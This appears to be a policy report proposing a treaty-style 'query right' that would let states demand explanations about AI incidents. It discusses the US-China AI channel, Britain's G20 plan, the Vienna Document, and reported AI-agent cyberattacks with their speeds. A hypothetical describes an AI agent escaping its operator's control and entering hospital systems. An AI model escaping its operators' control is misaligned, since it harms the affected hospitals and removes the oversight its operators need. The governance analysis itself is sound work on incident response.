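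The American and Chinese announcements described the channel differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council as promising one "for AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use that name, although the Chinese text did not use it.

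The choice between "AI incident" and "SI incident" could one day matter, though for now it looks like a matter of taste. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" (SI) for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary model could claim that no "SI incident" had taken place. Russia avoided Ukraine's questions in a similar way, by disputing that its military activity was "unusual".

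Neither announcement gives a time limit for a warning or a reply. Bessent gave more detail about the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he wanted a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. The wider dialogue would let both sides compare how they test advanced models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it contains no commitment to slow development. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

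Under a notification mechanism, each side warns the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so the government with the problem decides whether the other hears about it. The Vienna Document's procedure instead starts with the government that has a concern. Notification suits an accident, such as a model that has escaped its developer and is spreading through foreign networks, because the government responsible wants help and wants to avoid blame. It does little for a government that has noticed something odd but received no warning. That government could presumably send a question through the same channel, but it would have no right to an answer.

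Calls between the two countries have gone unanswered before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. If China had promised to reply within two days, his silence would have been a breach that other governments could have held against China, even though the promise would not have made him take the call.

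The AI talks grew out of trade talks, which may also matter. China's commerce ministry described the September exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials meet often, which helps keep AI on the agenda. But the summit extended the trade truce by only two months, and if the truce collapsed, a government might suspend everything connected with it. A crisis line is most valuable when other relations are bad, so it would be safer to staff it with people who would answer even during a trade dispute.

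*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An incident with an autonomous warship could fall under the AI channel or the memorandum. Unless the two governments agree beforehand which one applies, a duty officer may lose the first hour finding out which line to use.

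### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and wants it to adopt what Andy Burnham, the prime minister, calls a Manchester Compact on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
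- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and "quick to report incidents".
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second aim is the relevant one, and it places a duty on developers. Nothing in the proposal would let one government question another. The word "quick" is as vague as the "prompt" response in paragraph 17 of the Vienna Document. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these could still include a specific time limit.

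Britain has no law that requires AI developers to report incidents, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government wants an international agreement before it introduces one. A pending cyber security bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, mainly by victims such as hospitals, water companies and data centres, but victims seldom know which AI model the attacker used.

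A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, shows how little Britain could demand from abroad. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. If investigators traced it to a group in another OSCE country, Britain could request consultations under the OSCE's voluntary cyber measures but could not insist on them. If they traced the tools to a particular model, Britain could ask its developer for information. Burnham did something similar on 28 November, when he pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. Prime ministers of large countries get such calls answered, but the companies answer as a courtesy.

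Britain will need American agreement, because the G20 works by consensus. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A duty to answer questions wouldn't stop anyone from building a model, so it might meet less resistance than a limit on development. American officials could still see it as a way for rivals to gather information about American companies.

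### Borrowing from the Vienna Document for military AI

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) makes the most developed case for applying the OSCE's rules to AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, expects no update of the Vienna Document soon, because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed the trust an update would need. He therefore recommends that OSCE states adopt the document's measures voluntarily and that countries elsewhere copy them.

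Miotto's argument depends on the difference between a weapon and its software. He thinks governments will not let rivals inspect the software, because an inspection could reveal its weaknesses. An inspection might not prove much anyway, since researchers disagree about how to test whether an AI system will behave as its designers intended. But a neighbour may not need to see the code. Miotto suggests that if a state sends drones with AI navigation to patrol a border, the neighbour is likely to care more about why they are there than about how well they navigate.

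His main proposals follow from this:

- In the Vienna Document's exchange on defence planning, states would add their spending on military AI, their research, the weapons that contain AI and any new doctrine for using them. Other states could already ask for clarification under the existing rules.
- When a malfunction causes a hazardous incident, the contact points under paragraph 17 would explain it quickly, before the other side took it for an attack.
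- States would share basic facts about such incidents, including the place, the type of weapon and what went wrong, perhaps over the OSCE's network between capitals.
- A state that deployed a new type of weapon containing AI would demonstrate it to the others, showing for example how an armoured vehicle finds its own way, without revealing the software.

Miotto has some evidence that rivals would agree to the milder measures. Research on military cyber forces suggests that even unfriendly states will exchange information about doctrine and organisation, though they refuse to let others watch their exercises. OSCE states negotiated their cyber measures between 2013 and 2016, when relations with Russia were already poor.

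The demonstrations look weakest, because the existing duty applies to new types of major weapon, and an army can change how an old tank behaves by installing new software. If it does so every few months, its neighbours will learn little from a demonstration held when the tank was new.

Paragraph 17 is more promising. It concerns incidents involving military forces, whatever caused them. If a drone strays across a border, the neighbour can ask about it whether the fault lay with the pilot, the hardware or an AI system. Georgia questioned Russia over a lost drone in 2008 under the stricter paragraph 16, without needing special provisions on drones. Miotto may therefore be too cautious when he writes that the Vienna Document does not cover military uses of AI and would need an update to do so.

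Miotto's only proposals based on Chapter III concern hazardous incidents. He does not build on paragraph 16, although his example of drones patrolling a border is close to the kind of case it was written for.

He also considers only AI inside the weapons that the Vienna Document lists, such as tanks and combat aircraft, which excludes warships and the control of nuclear weapons. He treats general AI as strictly hypothetical. The incidents covered by the American and European laws involve general-purpose models that companies build and run, and exchanging data about armoured vehicles would not reveal those incidents.

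### Earlier lists of measures

Two lists from before the current round of diplomacy contain most of the ideas now under discussion. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, deals mainly with armed forces and was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker and colleagues, reports on a workshop on general-purpose models and what companies as well as governments could do.

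| Idea | List | State of play in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | Shoker and colleagues | United States and China have agreed to set up a channel |
| Sharing incidents | Shoker and colleagues | Companies report to some governments; exchange between states is only planned |
| Published descriptions of a model's abilities and limits | Shoker and colleagues | Common among large companies; California requires a version |
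| Marking AI-generated content | Shoker and colleagues | The EU's AI Act contains a duty to do so |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Horowitz and Scharre | American and Chinese presidents affirmed it in 2024 |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous military vehicles | Horowitz and Scharre | No international agreement |
| Areas where autonomous weapons may not go | Horowitz and Scharre | No international agreement |

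Governments and companies have made the most progress on measures that require them to give up the least. A company can publish a description of its model and still sell it, and a president loses nothing by promising not to hand over a decision he already intends to keep. Ideas that would restrict what armed forces do in the field have made the least progress.

Horowitz and Scharre based their rules for autonomous vehicles on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep their warships and aircraft from harassing one another. Under the agreement, the two navies could raise dangerous encounters directly through their naval attachés and review them at a yearly meeting. A similar agreement for uncrewed ships and aircraft would give each side someone to ask after a near miss, even if it set no deadline for the reply.

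## Drafting a right to demand an explanation in an AI-related crisis

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence. The treaty's dispute clause is the closest thing to a model text for AI. A state that suspects a breach can question another state, which must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. But a state would have to accept the halt to gain the right to ask, and few governments are ready to accept it.

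Governments could agree on a query right, meaning a right to put a question to another state and receive an answer by a fixed deadline, without agreeing on anything else about AI. A short version might read:

1. A state may request an explanation from another state when it has a security concern about an event in which AI may have played a part. Such events include attacks by AI agents across a border, a model operating outside its operator's control, the theft of a model's weights, and a large unexplained increase in AI capability or computing power.
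2. The request describes what the asking state has observed. It may go to every state whose territory, companies or public bodies appear to be involved, either directly or through a neutral body.
3. The questioned state acknowledges the request within 4 hours, sends the facts it has within 24 hours and gives a full answer within five days.
4. Each state gives one authority the legal power to obtain those facts from companies at any hour.
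5. The questioned state may withhold a detail to protect a secret, but it must say what kind of detail it is withholding and why.
6. If a reply is late or unsatisfactory, the asking state may call a meeting of all the parties, which takes place within 24 hours. With the support of five other states, it may also appoint experts to report on the facts. Neither step needs the questioned state's consent.

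This wording is a proposal, and so are the arguments for it below where they name no source.

### What may prompt a question

Drafters of this right would have to choose between a trigger based on numbers and one based on concern. The best evidence on triggers for AI comes from *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten incidents. They judged that five needed international coordination, two needed information sharing and three needed neither. The sample is small, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently.

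That work shows how high thresholds can miss serious events. California's law sets thresholds of a billion dollars in property damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below both. The EU's rules for banks set lower and more numerous thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. A bank can apply these because it knows how many clients it has, but a foreign government seldom knows how many people an incident has affected, so it could not tell whether it was allowed to ask for an explanation.

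Gomez and colleagues also advise against waiting for harm. A developer may notice the theft of a model's weights, but the damage happens on other people's computers. They therefore recommend escalating at once if a developer loses a model's weights or control of a model, or if a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list proposed above includes the loss of weights and of control. It omits weapons advice because outsiders can rarely observe a private conversation with a model, though a state that learned of one through an arrest could still ask for an explanation on the ground of concern.

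A query right should depart from their criteria in two places. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the Indian authorities had broken up, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That makes sense for deciding whether to raise an international alarm, but a government that sends a question is often trying to find out whether AI was involved, so "may have played a part" is enough. They also discarded a case of military targeting, in line with the exemptions for armed forces in existing laws. But incidents involving armed forces are the most likely to lead to war between states, so a query right that excluded them would be of little use in the worst crises.

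Computing power looks like the easiest thing to quantify. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and inspectors inside a data centre could check that figure. A government observing from outside mostly sees how much electricity the data centre uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts, and that about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. A new load of 130 megawatts is hard to hide, but a government couldn't tell from it whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

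Any figure in megawatts would also go out of date. According to the same study, chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same electricity supports about four times as much computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. A state could stay under a fixed threshold the way armies keep exercises just below 13,000 troops.

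A sudden jump in capability is even harder to define. Outsiders might notice an attack more skilful than any known model could manage, or a burst of scientific results from one laboratory. The asking state should describe what it saw and ask for an explanation, because a general question about another country's most advanced models would not get a specific answer.

A trigger based on concern could invite nuisance questions. The Vienna Document's record is reassuring, with only about 30 known requests in more than three decades, but AI incidents are far more common than unexplained troop movements. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). If each one led to a diplomatic request, foreign ministries would soon stop reading them.

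Three rules would limit the number of requests. A request must be based on something the requesting state has observed, the police and cyber agencies would continue to handle ordinary crime, and no state could have more than three unanswered requests to the same government at a time. A yearly limit would work less well than a limit on unanswered requests, because states would rush to use their requests early in the year, as they do with inspections under the Vienna Document.

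### Who may ask, and whom

Any single state should be able to demand an explanation, as under the Vienna Document, because finding other states to support the demand could take longer than the attack. Their support matters more later, when the asking state wants experts to investigate.

Some governments would still rather not ask in their own name. A small country may depend on the other state for trade, or may have learned of the problem from an informant. It could send its question to a neutral body, which would ask the other government in the body's own name, much as the World Health Organization (WHO) asks about outbreaks. No such body exists for AI. Until governments create one, they could name a few states in advance to pass questions on. The intermediary should have to forward the question within an hour or two, because otherwise asking anonymously would delay the answer.

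Deciding whom to ask for an explanation is harder when the activity involves AI than when it involves troops, because a tank brigade is in one place and belongs to one army. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that Google's investigators found a campaign in which AI agents stole thousands of credentials and sent their traffic out from the victim's own addresses, so anyone who traced it would have arrived at the victim.

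The attacker, the model and the computers can also belong to three different countries. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Telegram messages to direct an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The agent looked for targets and launched attacks on its own, but the damage Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. The hacker may not live in China, and the computers running the agent could be anywhere.

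The asking state should therefore be able to question several governments at once and put a different question to each. The country where the servers are can find out who rents them. The developer's home government can ask the company whether it has closed the account. The request to the attacker's own government is the most delicate and can wait until the others have answered. None of these requests should have to accuse anyone. The wording "appear to be involved" lets a state ask a neighbour for help without calling it an attacker.

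### A government that must first find out

Unlike a general staff, which knows where its brigades are, a government often doesn't know what a company's model did the night before. Gomez and colleagues found that for most types of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost only to the developers, who have the least reason to report them. A government's promise to answer within 24 hours is therefore meaningless unless it can make companies answer faster than that.

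Four legal powers would do most of the work:

- Large developers and cloud providers name someone whom the authority can reach at any hour.
- They answer its urgent questions within 12 hours, starting with what they already know.
- They keep records of how customers use their systems for a fixed period, perhaps six months.
- The authority may pass the relevant facts to a foreign government, even if the law otherwise treats a company's report as confidential.

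The 12-hour limit is demanding but not absurd. Since April 2025, Swiss operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a cyberattack within 24 hours of discovering it and complete the report within the next 14 days, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Information for authorities* (2026). A company in the middle of an attack has less time to spare than a developer answering a foreign government's question. American companies once had five working days to answer questions about chemicals, which would use up the whole period allowed here for a full answer.

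Many countries would have to pass a law first, and a political promise cannot replace that law. A state could join on the understanding that it will legislate within two years and do what it can in the meantime.

Sometimes an honest government will investigate and find nothing. The NCSC reports that attackers rely on "cheap, capable open models" or on illegally resold access. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so its developer has no record of what it did. "We do not know" must therefore be an acceptable answer, but a government could easily abuse it by not asking its companies.

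*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that governments notify legislatures of certain offensive operations, but its rule has a similar gap. The duty starts only when the executive itself reaches a finding, so an executive can escape it by never reaching one, and the study concludes that the rule cannot close this gap by itself. A query right avoids part of the problem because another state triggers the duty to reply. To address the rest, the reply should have to list whom the authority questioned, when, and what they said. A government that had questioned nobody would then have to admit it or tell a lie that the company's staff could contradict.

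### The deadline and the speed of AI

The strongest objection to copying the Vienna Document's 48-hour deadline is that AI can act too quickly for it. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* gives the clearest measurement, from a ransomware case its team investigated. The attacker's AI agents got through a company's defences in less than ten hours, work that normally takes human teams about two weeks. They used more than 50 known techniques and then wrote an 80-page report on the weaknesses they had found. At that rate, an attacker could complete almost five break-ins in a row within 48 hours, which would take human teams nearly ten weeks, and could also run several at once.

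Other investigators have found similar speeds. The theft of credentials that Google described took less than six hours. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant also found a system of agents that exploited known flaws without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Microsoft says AI has cut the time an attack takes to minutes once the attacker is inside a network (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). All these companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in alarming people, but governments describe the same trend. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026). The Swiss NCSC (2026)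 expects more attacks that are both fast and successful.

The table sets these speeds against the proposed deadlines, on the generous assumption that the victim's government asks the moment the event begins.

| Event | How long it takes | What the asking state has by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agents steal thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours | An acknowledgement |
| Agents break through a company's defences | Under 10 hours | An acknowledgement |
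| AI that does its own research becomes far more capable | Months or a few years (forecast) | A full answer, a meeting and an expert report |

Diplomatic deadlines are too slow to stop an attack that ends within hours. Technicians and automatic defences have to do that, and it would be dishonest to present a query right as a way to do it. Answers are still useful afterwards. In Unit 42's case, the agents had set up several overlapping ways back into the network, and a victim would benefit from learning which ones to look for even a day later. The victim's government also has to decide whether to blame another state and perhaps retaliate, which usually takes days. In Unit 42's case, a human chose the aims and made the important decisions, and a government will want to know who that human was before it acts.

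A single deadline would work badly. A short one would lead honest governments to send empty replies, and a long one would leave the asking state not knowing, during the worst hours, whether anyone had read its message. Scher and colleagues allow 36 hours for an acknowledgement, which is too long during an attack. A four-hour deadline for acknowledgement is shorter than either measured attack, and a duty officer can meet it without knowing anything about the event. The 24 hours for the first facts follow WHO's rule on outbreaks, and the five days for a full answer come from the draft treaty.

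Breakthroughs in AI research leave more time. Scher and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research and produces substantially superhuman systems "in months or a few years". They cite independent experts whose median dates for the start of such a loop range from 2028 to 2033. This is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a loop. If it made AI progress twelve times faster, the five days allowed for a full answer would bring as much progress as two months at the old pace. That is a lot, but a government could still act on the answer. The greater risk is that nobody outside the laboratory notices the loop for weeks, and a deadline for answering cannot help with that.

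The deadlines should go in an annex that the parties can change by a large majority. The NCSC warned of "a major step change" in what AI can do for attackers (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026), so even deadlines that seem strict now may soon be too long. Requiring consensus to change them, as the Vienna Document does, could keep them in place for years.

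### What the answer contains and what it may leave out

Governments will object that a query right exposes secrets, and for AI the objection has some force. Model weights are worth stealing, and an account of how a model escaped may show others how to make one escape. Much of what a worried neighbour needs is less sensitive, however. For an attack or a loss of control, a reply should cover:

- whether the system is still running, and who can stop it;
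- where copies of it may exist;
- which systems abroad it has reached, as far as anyone knows;
- the traces it leaves, so that others can search for them;
- what the operator and the authorities have done, and when the next update will come.

Traces are the most useful item on the list. Unit 42 found that AI agents leave recognisable traces, such as the structured text files they use to pass information to each other. A government can share these traces without revealing anything about how the model works.

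A reply about an unexplained increase in computing power should state the operator, the purpose and the approximate scale, whether the site is training a general-purpose model, and who checks its safety. Governments will find these questions harder to answer because they concern commercial and military plans. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* addresses the same concern about secrecy by asking a government only to confirm that it has reviewed an operation and to give its conclusion, without the underlying evidence. It also notes that courts and parliamentary committees already examine classified material in closed sessions. A neutral body could likewise hear the sensitive part of a reply in a closed session and tell the asking state only whether it supported the rest.

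That proposal also cites a Canadian rule that a government invoking an exclusion must give its reasons. A query right should include the same requirement. If a state refuses to say how many chips it has "because the site does military work," it has at least disclosed that work, and the asking state can judge whether the explanation fits what it has seen.

Unlike the Vienna Document, a query right for AI should require that all participating states receive only the request and a summary, and that the technical details go only to the states at risk. If dozens of governments received a description of an unrepaired flaw, attackers would probably get it too.

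### Experts, and steps that need no consent

A right to demand an explanation is weak if the next step depends on the state that failed to give one. The draft superintelligence treaty has this weakness. Once its Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors may visit up to 20 times a year. But the Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The suspected state must also approve the inspectors, so it could delay a visit by rejecting proposed inspectors.

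It is easier to use experts who work from outside the questioned state, as under the OSCE's Moscow mechanism. This would suit AI fairly well because much of the evidence is outside that state. Victims have logs, cloud companies operate in several countries, and former employees can talk. Scher and colleagues also propose protection and asylum for whistleblowers, which could matter more than any right of entry when a state controls the site.

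The experts may be too busy to help. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a specialist who spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies under attack and found that the response firms he rang for help had no capacity left. A crisis serious enough for a government to use its query right would probably coincide with such a rush. Governments should therefore agree on a small group of experts and pay them in advance.

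They should also practise using the query right. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that rates countries' preparations for AI risks, covers whether a country has joined international exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. An exercise for a query right would take few resources. One government could send another a test question on a Sunday night, and both could time how long the duty officer takes to find someone who understands it.

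The meeting needs less preparation. A state can call one as soon as a deadline passes, so a government that ignores a request will face a meeting 28 hours after receiving it. Under the proposed deadlines, a government that uses all its allotted time will face one after six days. The government can stay away, as Russia did in February 2022, but it cannot prevent the other states from comparing what they know.

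### An accident the questioned state wants to clear up

In a hypothetical case, a company in State B uses an AI agent to test its customers' computer defences, and the agent escapes the company's control over a weekend.

| Hours from the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 before | The agent leaves its test network and starts logging into hospital systems in State A. |
| 2 before | State A's cyber agency finds the same traces in eight hospitals and follows the traffic to a cloud provider in State B. |
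| 0 | State A sends its request. It asks who runs the agent, whether it is still running and what it has reached. |
| 2 | State B's duty officer acknowledges the request and names a contact. |
| 6 | The cloud provider, on the authority's order, names its customer. |
| 8 | The company finds the agent still running and stops it. State B tells State A at once. |
| 22 | State B sends its first facts, including a list of traces and the names of eleven hospitals. |
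| 30 | State A finds a copy of the agent in one of the three hospitals it had not known about, and removes it. |
| 115 | State B explains in its full answer how the agent escaped and what the company has changed. |

The agent had entered eight hospitals before State A could ask anything, and no wording of the right would have prevented that. But State A learns about three more victims and finds a copy of the agent that might have started again on Monday. Its ministers can also tell the public within a day that the evidence points to an accident, which matters if a newspaper has already reported an attack from State B and some politicians are demanding a response.

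A friendly government would probably have helped without an agreement, and cyber agencies often cooperate informally. The agreement mainly helps between midnight and Monday morning. Under it, State B has an officer on duty, a legal order it can use on a Sunday, and permission to send a company's data abroad. Without these, a willing government might have needed until Tuesday to learn the name of the cloud provider's customer.

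State A can also check State B's explanation against its hospitals' logs, which should show the logins ending at about the time State B says the agent stopped. If the logins continue, either the company has missed a copy of the agent or State B is not telling the truth, and State A can ask again.

### A programme the questioned state wants to hide

In the second invented case, State C is secretly training a very capable model at a site it describes as a weather research centre. State D notices that the site draws about 130 megawatts, far more than it would expect of such a centre. An informant has also told State D what the site is for.

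| Time from the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | State D asks who operates the site, what it is for and whether it is training a general-purpose model. It mentions the electricity but not the informant. |
| 3 hours | State C acknowledges the request. |
| 22 hours | State C replies that the site forecasts the weather and that nothing unusual is happening there. |
| 26 hours | State D asks how much electricity the site uses and how many AI chips it has. |
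| 118 hours | State C answers that the site uses 40 megawatts. It withholds the number of chips, citing commercial secrecy. |
| 120 hours | State D calls a meeting. |
| 144 hours | The parties meet. State C attends and repeats its answer. |
| 150 hours | Five states join State D in appointing experts. State C refuses to let them in. |
| Day 20 | The experts report that the site draws about 130 megawatts, so the declared use accounts for less than a third of it. They cannot say what the rest is for. |

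The training run continues throughout, and nothing in the procedure can stop it. State C has met every deadline while giving up little. It has also learned from the question that State D is watching the site, so it may move some of the work elsewhere or look for the informant. State D might reasonably decide to keep collecting evidence before asking.

If it does ask, it learns more from the false electricity figure than from the refusal to count the chips. Scher and colleagues note that military and intelligence agencies run large data centres that have nothing to do with AI. An innocent government may well refuse to discuss them, so the refusal is weak evidence, as it would be from a state that refuses every question. But an innocent weather centre would have little reason to declare 40 megawatts while drawing 130.

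The question about electricity was useful because State D could check the answer. A state that suspects concealment should ask only questions whose answers it can check. The number of chips would have revealed more about the programme, but State D could not have verified the figure.

By day 20, five governments have also looked at the evidence, and State D has an expert report that it didn't write. It can use both to argue for limits on chip sales to State C, or for talks. It might instead speed up its own programme and use the failed exchange as an excuse. State D could make the same decision if it kept its suspicion to itself, with less chance that anyone would correct a mistake.
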